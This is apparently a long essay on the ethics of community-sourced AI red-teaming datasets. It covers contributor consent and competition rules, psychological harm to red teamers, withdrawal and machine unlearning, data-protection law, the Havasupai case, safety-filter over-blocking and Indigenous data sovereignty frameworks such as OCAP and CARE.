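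In a competition, the problem is instead what entrants commit themselves to. Nobody had power over the entrants in the African challenge, and most people who signed up dropped out without trouble. *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026), the results post, counts 320 participants, while 1,219 people had joined. But entering the challenge counts as accepting Zindi's rules, which Zindi can update at any time. The rules allow commercial use of the challenge data, and a team member cannot leave once the team has made a submission.

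These rules are sensible for awarding prizes fairly, but they are a poor substitute for consent to a dataset. Entrants cannot give informed consent to terms that do not exist yet. The ban on leaving a team may prevent cheating, but it also gives a member who has second thoughts no obvious way to withdraw. The challenge page has no content warning, offer of support or procedure for withdrawing an attack, although Zindi's general terms also apply. By GSMA's count, violence made up 6.3% of the final benchmark and hate or harassment another 6.1%. An organiser could ask entrants separately whether their attacks may go into a public dataset, and let those who refuse still compete. It would lose some attacks, but it would know that the remaining contributors had chosen to share their attacks as well as to compete.

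### Psychological harm and safeguards

As recently as December 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* found little empirical research on how the work affects red teamers. Red teamers were usually compared with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries an additional risk because the tester helps create the material, often by playing a racist or an abuser. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In one study they cite, people who were better at red teaming felt worse about themselves.

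Much of their argument rests on analogies with actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators. They also point to an experiment in which people gave pretend electric shocks to a virtual character and showed physical signs of stress, even when the character communicated only by text. However, red teamers in an early study at Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. The risk probably also depends on the assignment, since a contributor who asks a polite question about presents for a baby does not have to impersonate anyone.

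Kim and colleagues measured how red teaming for a prejudice affects people whom that prejudice targets. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. Distress and negative feelings both rose, with effect sizes of about 1, which is conventionally considered large. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although the last result barely reached statistical significance. Their personal self-esteem did not change significantly.

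Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One reported a pounding heart and a tendency to accept the chatbot's insults passively, and two felt that their futures might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and participants said that protecting others gave them a sense of agency. Nobody reported sustained distress afterwards, but the study measured people straight after the task, so it cannot show how long the effects last. It also had no comparison group. These reactions followed less than an hour of work, and the PLACES project was planned to run for twelve weeks.

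In PLACES, Rastogi and colleagues warned students about distressing content and gave them practical tips, such as working in short chunks, taking breaks and talking to other participants. They also gave them a list of outside sources of psychological help. They budgeted for a counsellor only in Punjab, where roughly 39% of the students used the service. If that figure refers to the 120 students who submitted prompts, it is about 47 people.

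This number is high enough that the other three universities should probably have provided a counsellor too, because a list of links leaves a distressed student to find and perhaps pay for help. It does not show that 39% were harmed by the images. Some students may have gone to the counsellor as a precaution or to discuss unrelated problems, and there is no figure for how many would have used a free counsellor anyway.

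Kim and colleagues went further, with the help of a certified counselling psychologist. Researchers trained in counselling watched for signs of distress, and participants had a break with guided breathing before a debriefing. Anyone could stop early and still receive full pay. The team also screened applicants with a questionnaire about trauma and excluded seven who showed warning signs. That was prudent, but in projects that recruit people for their experience of harm, screening may exclude those with the most relevant experience. An organiser could offer them a role that does not involve provoking the model, such as advising on categories.

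Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing from actors, who use debriefings and small rituals to separate themselves from a role. A red teamer might use a separate account for the work and talk afterwards with other testers about how it felt. Confidentiality agreements can make people afraid to talk, so an organiser should make clear that contributors may discuss their feelings, even if not the flaws they found. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), practitioners observed that writing as an invented person gave them some psychological distance. This approach may suit professional testers better than community contributors, whose prompts are valuable partly because they draw on their own lives.

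### Withdrawing a record

Dropping out stops further work, but it does not remove prompts that the contributor has already submitted. Rastogi and colleagues describe a right to drop out of PLACES but do not describe a procedure for deleting earlier submissions. One interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) felt informed when consenting to a use of data, but then found that in some contexts they could not withdraw.

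Deletion is easiest in the master file, where the organiser has to find the contributor's records and remove them, then do the same in backups, translations and working copies. In *HABIT*, Song and colleagues promise to do all this if a participant withdraws before publication, and to remove the material from their own training and testing. But the organiser can only find the records if it knows who wrote them. Because of the processing error in the Karnataka part of PLACES, the organisers could not match over 4,300 of its 7,536 records to a student who asked for deletion. Participants may also disagree about whether to delete a prompt that grew out of a group discussion.

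If a participant withdraws after publication, Song and colleagues promise to remove their recordings from every site the team controls within fourteen business days and to leave them out of all later releases. They also tell participants that copies other people have already downloaded "cannot be recalled". An organiser that knows who downloaded the file can ask them to delete the record, but usually cannot check that they did. Deleting it would also not remove the record from a dataset that someone else has derived from the original, as *UbuntuGuard* was from some of Amplify's queries.

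The last place is a trained model. Machine unlearning attempts to remove a record's influence from it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing a model with the same probability distribution as one trained from the start on the same data without the records to be forgotten. Approximate methods aim for something close to this. The paper distinguishes both from suppression, in which a model stops giving an answer but the information may remain recoverable.

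Retraining without the record meets the strict definition, but *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes it as computationally prohibitive for large language models. Most developers would therefore have to use approximate methods, and recent tests of these are discouraging. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, trained a model to memorise details such as their postcodes, and then applied five unlearning methods to some of those details. After one method, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers could still recover up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes by examining its internal scores.

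That is the worst case in an artificial set-up, and it required access to the model's internals. Anyone can get that access if the developer publishes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hostile questioning, which is that good scores on standard unlearning tests can create a false sense of security.

Tests for deletion can also be wrong. A common one measures how accurately someone can guess whether a record was in the training data, and developers take accuracy no better than chance as a sign that deletion worked. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) tried this test on two small language models and two sets of texts. On one set, the test gave the wrong result even for a model that had been retrained without the records. On the pairing of texts and model where the test was valid, none of the three approximate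 deletion methods passed the full audit, which also checked whether the model remained useful.

Deletion works much better in systems designed for it. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that stores part of what it learns as running totals, so deleting a record mostly means subtracting its contribution. On 11 of 15 datasets of images, text and tables, the predictor came within two percentage points of the accuracy of an established exact method. It also deleted records between 4 and 483 times faster on some tasks with few categories. Removing every trace of an input reduced accuracy further.

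This is a predictor, not a chatbot, but a filter that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe also uses few categories. A developer might therefore be able to offer real withdrawal from a safety filter by planning for it before training.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) instead lets data owners train a module of a language model themselves and share the module rather than the data. A developer should be able to remove a module trained on one community's prompts more easily than it could remove their effects from a whole model. However, few communities have the computing equipment and skills to train a module, and some of the data may leak. In one test of a model with a mathematics module, the researchers measured an extraction rate of 0.7%.

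A contributor who withdraws might not want the model to unlearn what they taught it. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the record about white broom, and the contributor later withdraws because the developer's profits seem unfair. If unlearning worked perfectly, the chatbot might go back to recommending funeral flowers for a baby's room. If it had also learned the custom from other records, removing this one might change nothing. Withdrawal from training makes more sense for private details than for knowledge the contributor hopes the model will keep.

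For now, an honest organiser would give contributors a cooling-off period before anyone publishes their prompts or trains models on them, and would promise complete deletion during that time. Afterwards, it could promise to delete its own copies and leave the prompts out of future releases and training, but it could not promise to undo what others had already done with them.

### What data-protection law adds

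Data-protection law can give people rights that an organiser's consent form leaves out. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. People can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. These rights have exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair. When an organisation relies on consent, people can withdraw it, although this does not make earlier use unlawful. Stricter conditions apply to information on subjects such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which are common in red teaming. The GDPR does not protect everyone, so a student in Ghana or Karnataka may have to rely on national law.

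A record can contain personal data about the contributor, whose name or account may be attached to the prompt, or whose own experience may be in it. It can also contain personal data about anyone the prompt describes. Several of the model prompts that the PLACES team circulated to supervisors were about named Indian politicians, and some of Tattle's Hindi prompts concern the identity of victims of sex crimes. A contributor cannot consent for these people, who may have rights over the record even if the contributor is happy with it. Organisers should look for such problems before collecting anything. The board that reviewed *RealityTest* considered whether the study needed a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of the risks to people whose data an organisation uses.

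It is less clear what these rights require once a model has been trained on the data. Hu and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring erasure from machine-learning systems on request, but the regulation does not mention trained models. Their results also suggest that developers would struggle to comply. Enforcement has been uncertain too. Xu and colleagues report that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and that a court later overturned the decision.

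Anonymisation ends a contributor's GDPR rights over a record, including the right to have it erased, because data that nobody can reasonably link to a person is no longer personal data. It therefore protects contributors' privacy but takes away their control. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes a survey whose participants were told that they could withdraw by closing the browser window while answering, and that all responses would be anonymised. This is reasonable for a short survey, but a red-teaming contributor may only have reason to object months later, when a company announces a product.

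An organiser can postpone the problem by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. While the organiser holds the key, the records are still personal data for it, and it can still find a contributor's records. Song and colleagues store names and consent forms separately from the *HABIT* recordings, and only the lead researcher can access those names and forms. Eventually deleting the key improves privacy, but the organiser should tell contributors the date in advance because it is also their last chance to withdraw.

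Removing names does not always make a record anonymous. If only three people from the valley took part, their neighbours might easily guess who explained the custom of the white broom, and that contributor could still have rights over the record under data-protection law. But the other residents could not use that law to have the custom removed from the dataset, because the custom itself is not information about any identifiable person.

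## Consent from communities in research ethics

Even if every contributor from the valley reads a clear form, validly consents to each use and never regrets it, a stranger could still learn from the dataset to send white broom to new parents, most of whom have never heard of the project. Medical researchers encountered this kind of group harm long before AI developers did, including in a well-known case in Arizona.

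### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai are a people of about 650 who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), an Arizona Court of Appeals decision, describes their dispute with Arizona State University (ASU) in detail. The judges had to decide only whether the lawsuits could go ahead, so they took the facts in the light most favourable to the Havasupai. Most of those facts came from an investigation by a lawyer hired by the Board of Regents, which governs the state's universities.

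In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an Arizona State University (ASU) anthropologist who had studied the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately, she applied for a grant to study schizophrenia among them, and won it. The tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. Researchers then drew blood from more than 200 people, and in exchange ASU let 15 members of the tribe attend some summer courses free.

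The diabetes research soon ended because Markow found too little genetic variation among the Havasupai to conclude that genes explained the disease. But researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the blood. They produced at least four doctoral dissertations and other papers, including some on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migrations from Asia to North America. The migration research conflicted with the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon.

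In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the Havasupai Tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence, asked how the researchers had obtained the donors' permission, and got an equivocal answer. Two months later the tribe banished Arizona State University's professors and employees from its reservation. In early 2004 the tribe and 52 of its members filed separate lawsuits. That March the tribe offered to settle for $50 million and the individuals for $10 million. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) reports that a federal judge dismissed the individuals' claims about informed consent. A state court then dismissed the remaining claims because the tribe and its members had not given facts to support the sums they demanded, but the appeals court reversed that decision in 2008.

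The two sides settled in April 2010. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood samples to the tribe, compensation for 41 people, scholarships, and a joint effort to raise money for a clinic and a high school. The 41 received $700,000 in total. No trial decided whether the donors' consent had covered the later studies.

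The Havasupai consent form mentioned research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", and Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* concludes that this wording would have permitted the additional studies. The wording fits research on schizophrenia much better than research on ancient migration. The donors believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research, and Sterling (2011), in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*, notes that most had not finished high school and many spoke English as a second language. Markow denied wrongdoing. The science writer Ricki Lewis later argued that the wrongs "never happened", but Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* points out that she does not appear to have spoken to any member of the tribe.

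Much of this was a failure of individual consent, and a form with separate choices might have prevented it. But even if all the donors had understood and agreed to the migration studies, most of the tribe, who had given no blood, would still have seen scientists use Havasupai blood to dispute their people's origins. The tribe's lawyers distinguished damage to members' personal privacy from damage to the tribe's "cultural and religious privacy". The settlement also reflected this distinction, with the money going to individuals and the blood to the tribe.

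Many archaeological findings contradict people's religious beliefs, and a finding does not wrong people merely by doing so. The Havasupai had a stronger complaint because the researchers had obtained the evidence from them for a different purpose, while offering help with a disease.

Removing the donors' names would not have helped. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* notes that samples that keep the group's name can still lead to stigma and other group harms. A safety dataset nearly always has to keep that name, because a developer cannot use the record about white broom without knowing whose graves it concerns. Unlike the blood, which ASU could return, a text that thousands of people have copied cannot be taken back, so the remedy would also be weaker.

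### The San Code and participatory research

The San are Indigenous peoples of southern Africa whose genes and knowledge of plants have long attracted researchers. The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) sets out four values and an approval process, and includes complaints about how earlier researchers behaved.

In the San code of research ethics, respect means that the San have a say at every stage of research and that researchers do not assume approval. The San complain that geneticists avoided their leaders and that others photographed breastfeeding mothers. Honesty means explaining the purpose, funding, possible harms and any later changes in clear, non-academic language. Justice and fairness require benefits for the community, which may be mostly non-monetary, such as training or work for translators. Care means that research should meet local needs and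 improve San lives. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the code, asked researchers to "come through the door, not the window". The San Council manages the approval process, from the first idea to publication.

The San can enforce the code through dispute resolution, by publishing offenders' names in a "black book" and by refusing to work with their institutions. These measures are a serious threat to an anthropologist who needs to return, but much less of one to a developer who can download a dataset without needing to meet the people it describes.

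Community-based participatory research (CBPR) instead makes members of the community partners in the research. Barbara Israel and three colleagues set out its principles in a 1998 review of public-health research, which UC ANR's *Introduction to Community-Based Research* reprints. They distinguish research in a community, which treats it as a location, from research with a community, whose members help to run the project. According to their eight principles, such research:

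- recognises the community as a unit of identity, with shared values, interests and needs
- builds on strengths and resources that the community already has
- gives all partners a share of control in every phase
- combines knowledge with action, for the benefit of all partners
- helps partners learn from one another and attends to inequalities between them
- works in repeated cycles of planning, study, action and review
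- treats health as general well-being and considers its social and economic causes
- shares findings with all partners in clear, respectful language, and consults participants before publication

A project can meet these goals to varying degrees. *Community-Based Participatory Research* describes a later list that adds a long-term commitment, and advises partners to choose their own principles because no single set suits everyone.

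Tattle partly met the principle of shared control, because its experts chose a topic and changed the definition of an unsafe response. Entrants in the African challenge had no comparable role. But full participation would take a lot of time from community members, and Israel and colleagues question whether communities always benefit from sharing every task. They suggest that members may do better to help interpret results than to learn statistical analysis. In red teaming, contributors could similarly work on the harm categories and leave the scoring software to the organiser.

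CBPR also has a gap when applied to safety datasets. Its principles mostly cover the work up to publication and the partners' own use of the findings, but a safety dataset may do most of its good and harm after publication, when companies that were never partners use it.

### How a safety dataset can harm a group

Abusers could use a published dataset as a reference book. Tattle's slur list includes notes on severity, which could help trolls choose what to post as well as help moderators decide what to remove. This risk is hypothetical, and it is probably smaller for slurs than for taboos. People who want to insult their neighbours usually know the slurs already, but few outsiders know about taboos like the one involving the broom. Someone with a chatbot could also use the dataset's explanations to write abuse in a language they cannot read.

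The evidence on over-blocking, in which a filter suppresses harmless speech, is much better. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several methods of reducing toxicity in GPT-2, an early language model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

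They traced the problem to two flaws in the training data. Crowdworkers who did not know African-American English often mistook it for toxic language. The models had also learned to associate the names of minority groups with toxicity, because so much abuse targets those groups.

Community-sourced red teaming should reduce the first problem, because people who know the language do the labelling, but it could make the second worse. A collection of attacks on a group contains many hostile sentences that name the group, and a filter trained on little else may learn to block the name. Organisers can reduce this risk by collecting harmless sentences on the same subjects. The Amplify classifier's gain in accuracy was on unsafe queries, so a community would also want to know how many harmless queries it blocks.

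More recent filters still have this problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines web sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had already flagged. Alibaba's chatbot filter Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively. Human annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the chatbot filters flagged. This is not a general error rate, because there were only two annotators, both linguistics students, and the researchers deliberately gave them many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

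A community that withholds its data for fear of over-blocking may end up with too little protection from hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services over-blocked speech about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people but often missed hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latinx people.

Filters have particular trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or solidarity. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. One filter, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and almost every hateful use, so it was probably reacting to the words alone. Its developers designed it mainly for chatbot conversations, and some of the other systems, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

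When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language was acceptable, the filter recognised more reclaimed uses but also became more lenient towards hateful ones. A contributor's explanation of a custom may therefore not be enough for a filter to apply it correctly.

A dataset can also turn a few people's opinions into the official account of what offends everyone in their group. The labels in this test came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), a study in which members of the targeted groups judged the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. Only 21 people completed the task, and they came from networks of AI researchers. They did not know who had written the posts, so missing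 context explains some of the disagreement. Interviews suggested that differences in upbringing and experience also contributed.

To compare the AI systems with people, Chance and Chang reduced these judgments to a majority vote. This is common practice, and part of their analysis also used the share of annotators behind each label. But for the slur against Black people, the majority came from about six annotators who barely agreed with one another, so the systems' near-zero agreement with "human" judgment may partly reflect that disagreement.

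A later user who received only the majority labels would not know that annotators had disagreed. Organisers can avoid this by publishing every annotator's answer. They can also keep the material outside the model, as in *Mod-Guide* (2026), where a language model looks up relevant entries in a collection of insensitive Bengali speech annotated by members of ethnic and religious minorities in Bangladesh. Correcting or removing an entry should then be easier than if the model had been trained on it.

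### Who can speak for a community?

If a dataset can harm a whole group, it seems natural to ask for the group's permission, but only some groups have a body that can give or refuse it. The Havasupai had a tribal council, and the San have the San Council. Nobody has that authority for Hindi speakers, Ghanaians abroad or gay people in South Korea.

For Sterling, a community leader can be the head of a tribe, the head of a church or synagogue, or a spokesperson for an informal community with a common interest. The informal spokesperson is the least convincing of these, because an organiser in a hurry can usually find one who will agree. Several civil-society groups in the Samiksha pilot were more careful and said they could not speak for users. In 1998, Israel and colleagues were already familiar with disputes about who represents a community and who gets left out.

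Recognised leaders may also silence dissenters. Experts in the Amplify project wrote prompts about customs for widows. If village elders had to approve these prompts, they might well reject the ones that describe how a custom hurts widows, and the dataset would then present the elders' view as the community's.

A veto can also deny protection to people who want it. Suppose a gay man in a conservative town wants to tell a red-teaming project that a chatbot recommends a "cure" for his orientation, but the town's leaders veto the project. The chatbot will keep giving him that advice. He also has a good claim to describe his own life without asking anyone's permission.

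Existing guidelines offer organisers limited help with these problems. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* reviewed 38 of them and found that many promised to protect a community without explaining how. Some recommended broad consent for "future research", which is close to what went wrong in Arizona.

One reply from research ethics is to match the amount of consultation to the risk. The Singapore puzzles about hidden codes needed almost none, but a list of slurs or funeral taboos needs a great deal. *Arizona State University Case*, a set of slides from the US National Institutes of Health, suggests that broad consent may need extra limits for groups that find certain topics sensitive. Before anyone writes a prompt, an organiser could ask people in the valley which subjects to leave out.

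An organiser can also consult several representatives, chosen partly because they are likely to disagree. For a record about widows, the organiser should ask widows as well as elders, and give more weight to whoever the record could hurt most. This makes it harder for leaders to silence people, although a widow who lives among the elders may still not feel free to speak.

It also helps to separate consent from consultation. Contributors decide whether an organiser may use their work, while other community members give advice that the organiser must consider and answer. This way, no single adviser can block a project that others want. A body with real authority over its members, such as the Havasupai council, has a stronger claim to a veto, and Indigenous peoples can also appeal to a collective right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC).

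### A group with no governing body

These replies are harder to defend when the group has no government. Suppose an organiser wants to publish a list of Hindi slurs against queer people, including some that queer people have reclaimed. Because the risk is high, the organiser consults a support group in Delhi, a helpline that serves small towns, younger people who use the words as jokes, and older people who remember them only as threats.

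They might all want the list to mark reclaimed uses, and want developers to test any filter on queer people's own conversations before releasing it, improvements that an organiser working alone might have missed. But they could easily disagree about whether to publish the list at all. The support group might want every platform to have it, while the helpline might fear that publishing it would make harassment in small towns worse.

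The organiser would then have to decide, and it is hardly neutral, because it wants to publish a dataset and it chose the advisers. It could give up some of this power by letting the first advisers nominate others and by publishing all the advisers' objections alongside its answers. If a serious objection remained, it could share the list with a few developers first, since it cannot take back a public release. It should also say whom it consulted and not claim that "the community" consented.

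Such consultation would probably improve the list, but it would not stop an organiser determined to publish. The advisers could refuse to help with the next round, though this threat, like the San Code's sanctions, only works against someone who needs further cooperation.

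## Indigenous data sovereignty and authority over data

An organiser that consults a community still makes the final decision. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty want Indigenous peoples to make it instead. They argue that a people has the right to govern data about its members, lands and knowledge, even data that outsiders collected and store overseas.

### Where the claim comes from

The Indigenous data sovereignty movement is older than the current AI boom. According to *Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession*, a First Nations committee overseeing a health survey in Canada created OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* that US tribes have increasingly written their own research rules over the past 50 years. Some of these rules make all data from a study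 the tribe's property and require researchers to return everything at the end. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, grew out of a 2015 workshop on what Indigenous rights mean for data.

Te Mana Raraunga describes Indigenous data sovereignty as making data subject to the laws of the nation they came from, whereas "data sovereignty" usually means that data are subject to the laws of the country that stores them. If an organiser collected prompts from Māori speakers and stored them on a server in Virginia, American law would still apply in practice, but Māori would claim the right to decide what happens to them.

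Indigenous peoples' claim to authority over data does not depend on copyright, which protects a particular piece of writing and not the custom it describes. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) traces the claim to self-determination, a people's right to run its own affairs, and says that mainstream ideas of intellectual property do not limit it. Authority does not require ownership. A government, for example, can regulate medical research on its citizens without owning the researchers' notes.

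The comparison with governments also has a weakness, because governments mostly regulate what happens within their borders. Carroll and colleagues (2022) report that about 78% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands. They argue that tribal citizenship continues wherever a citizen lives, but leave open how a tribe would govern data that others collect and keep outside its jurisdiction. A safety dataset whose contributors joined online is probably one of the hardest cases.

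### The UN Declaration and consent

The main international statement of these rights is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly of the United Nations (2007) adopted with 143 countries in favour. It does not directly bind a company or charity that collects prompts, because it is not a treaty and most of its duties fall on states.

Article 3 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to self-determination. Article 31 recognises their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and knowledge of plants, and their intellectual property in them. If the people of the imaginary valley were Indigenous, Article 31 would easily cover their custom about white broom. However, the Declaration does not mention data, and Article 31 has no consent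 clause.

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a people's collective right to accept or refuse actions that affect it, in advance and without pressure. It appears elsewhere in the Declaration in stronger and weaker forms. Nobody may relocate a people without its consent (Article 10), and states must prevent anyone from storing hazardous materials on its land without that consent (Article 29). Before states adopt laws that may affect a people (Article 19) or approve projects on its lands (Article 32), they must consult its representatives "in order to obtain" consent. That wording does not settle what happens if the people refuse.

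Article 11 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples comes closest to covering a safety dataset. It requires states to provide redress, which may include returning what was taken, but only after others have taken a people's cultural, intellectual, religious or spiritual property without their free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) or against their own laws.

No single article of the Declaration requires an organiser to get a people's consent before it collects prompts. Such a duty has to be inferred. A people can hardly control its knowledge if outsiders may record it first and discuss it later, and Article 11 already treats taking it without consent as a wrong. This inference seems reasonable, but a developer's lawyer could dispute it. The Indigenous data sovereignty movement's documents go further. Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), for example,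 make FPIC the basis for collecting and using all data from or about Māori.

### OCAP, Māori data sovereignty and CARE compared with FAIR

*The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) proposed that scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable, by computers as well as people. Sensitive data can stay closed and still be largely FAIR if the holder publishes a good description of the data and clear rules for access, though people often confuse FAIR with open access.

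The FAIR principles do not settle who should set the rules for access to data. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that what counts as good data management is usually "a decision for the data or repository owner". Their principles help that owner decide well, but do not address whether someone else should decide.

OCAP answers that question for First Nations in Canada. First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Understanding OCAP®* defines its four parts:

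- Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information.
- Control means that First Nations may seek control over every stage of research that affects them, including planning and review.
- Access means that they can obtain information about themselves wherever it is, and can decide who else may see it.
- Possession means physical control of the data.

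The committee that devised OCAP began with ownership, control and access, and soon added possession for a practical reason. A community that holds the only copy of its data can refuse a request by doing nothing, but one that owns the data without holding it may have to go to court. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022), every First Nation has an inherent right to make these decisions about its own information. An organiser therefore cannot certify its own compliance with OCAP. The Centre runs a course on OCAP but warns that completing it is not an endorsement of anyone's work.

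Te Mana Raraunga's six principles cover authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Several details would directly affect a safety dataset. Māori data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible, and their description should state at least where they came from, why and in what context they were collected, and who was involved. Māori decide which data are restricted (*tapu*) and which are open (*noa*). The principles leave some room for broad consent, provided stronger governance makes up for its vagueness.

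Indigenous and allied researchers drafted the CARE principles, which are meant to apply internationally, at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticises FAIR and similar rules for making data easier to share while ignoring history and differences in power. The drafters wanted data holders to follow both sets of rules, and their slogan was "Be FAIR and CARE".

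Suppose a foreign university holds prompts about an Indigenous people, publishes an excellent description of the prompts, and lets its own staff decide who gets access. The university could satisfy FAIR completely. By OCAP's standards, the Indigenous people would lack control and possession. By Te Mana Raraunga's, the file would be in the wrong country, and the university's staff should not have chosen the level of access. CARE might allow the university to keep the file, but the Indigenous people would have to set the rules and get some benefit from the data.

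These differences already cause trouble for researchers. The US National Institutes of Health requires researchers it funds to share genomic data, except where tribal law forbids it. But in 2022 Carroll and colleagues reported that some journal editors had asked researchers to submit data to federal databases when the researchers had agreed with the tribe not to share it.

Findability can still help Indigenous peoples. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that New Zealand's universities have no way to track the Māori research data they hold. Neither the universities nor Māori can govern data that nobody knows about. The same must be true of many AI developers, which have far more data to search.

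### A worked example: 2,000 prompts in an Indigenous language

In a hypothetical case, an organiser wants 2,000 adversarial prompts in the language of an Indigenous people with 30,000 members and an elected council. CARE does not specify when each decision should be made, so the last column below is a judgment about when it can still make a difference.

| Principle | What to decide | Who decides | Before which step |
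|---|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Whether the people want the project, which models to test, and what they will gain | The council, after asking speakers | The funding application |
| Authority to control | Whether to allow testing, training and publication; where to keep the file; who approves later users | The council for the people, and each contributor for their own work | Recruitment |
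| Responsibility | What the organiser must report, whom it will train, and who defines harm in the language | The council and the organiser, in a written agreement | The first writing session |
| Ethics | Which subjects are off limits, and what harm each use could do | Knowledge holders, and the members whom the prompts could hurt | The first writing session, and again before release |

The organiser has to ask how a project would benefit the community before applying for funding, because a grant usually fixes the project's aims. The Cherokee Nation, for instance, will support only research that involves close collaboration and addresses Cherokee needs. The council in this example might reply that hardly anyone uses a chatbot in the language, but many members use an English one at the clinic, so the English one is worth testing instead. The organiser might then have to change the project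 or drop it.

Under authority to control, the council's approval does not replace individual consent. One tribal code that Carroll and colleagues quote in their 2022 article requires approval from every affected community and every affected individual. A speaker can therefore decline to take part even after the council has agreed.

A refusal by the council is harder to handle if some speakers want to go ahead. Te Mana Raraunga's principles allow collective rights to prevail over individual ones "in some contexts", but do not list the contexts. The Declaration guarantees Indigenous individuals all ordinary human rights. A sensible division would let the council refuse an organised collection of the people's language and customs, but would not let it stop a member from complaining about what a chatbot told them.

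CARE's responsibility principle calls for openly available evidence of how data use benefits the people, so the organiser should report which developers used the prompts and whether they repaired the failures. It can only do this if it requires developers to commit to sharing that information. CARE also calls for an Indigenous data workforce. Paying two community members to learn to run the database would leave the people able to manage it themselves, whereas a prompt-writing workshop would contribute little to such a workforce.

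Under CARE's ethics principle, ethical data do not stigmatise Indigenous peoples or portray them in terms of deficit, but a good set of red-teaming prompts may be full of stereotypes about them. Taken literally, this rule would forbid the project. The best solution is to apply another part of the same principle, under which the people concerned should assess benefits and harms from their own perspective. They may decide that the prompts are worth collecting if they make chatbots less insulting, and they may want access restricted because of the stereotypes the prompts contain.

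### Knowledge that nobody should record

Some knowledge should stay out of the dataset altogether. Carroll and colleagues (2020) cite a Smithsonian Institution policy on sensitive material in its digital collections. Such material may belong to particular individuals, clans or societies, may require the right level of knowledge to understand, or may harm a community if outsiders see it. A red-teaming organiser can avoid creating such records, whereas the Smithsonian has to manage those it already holds.

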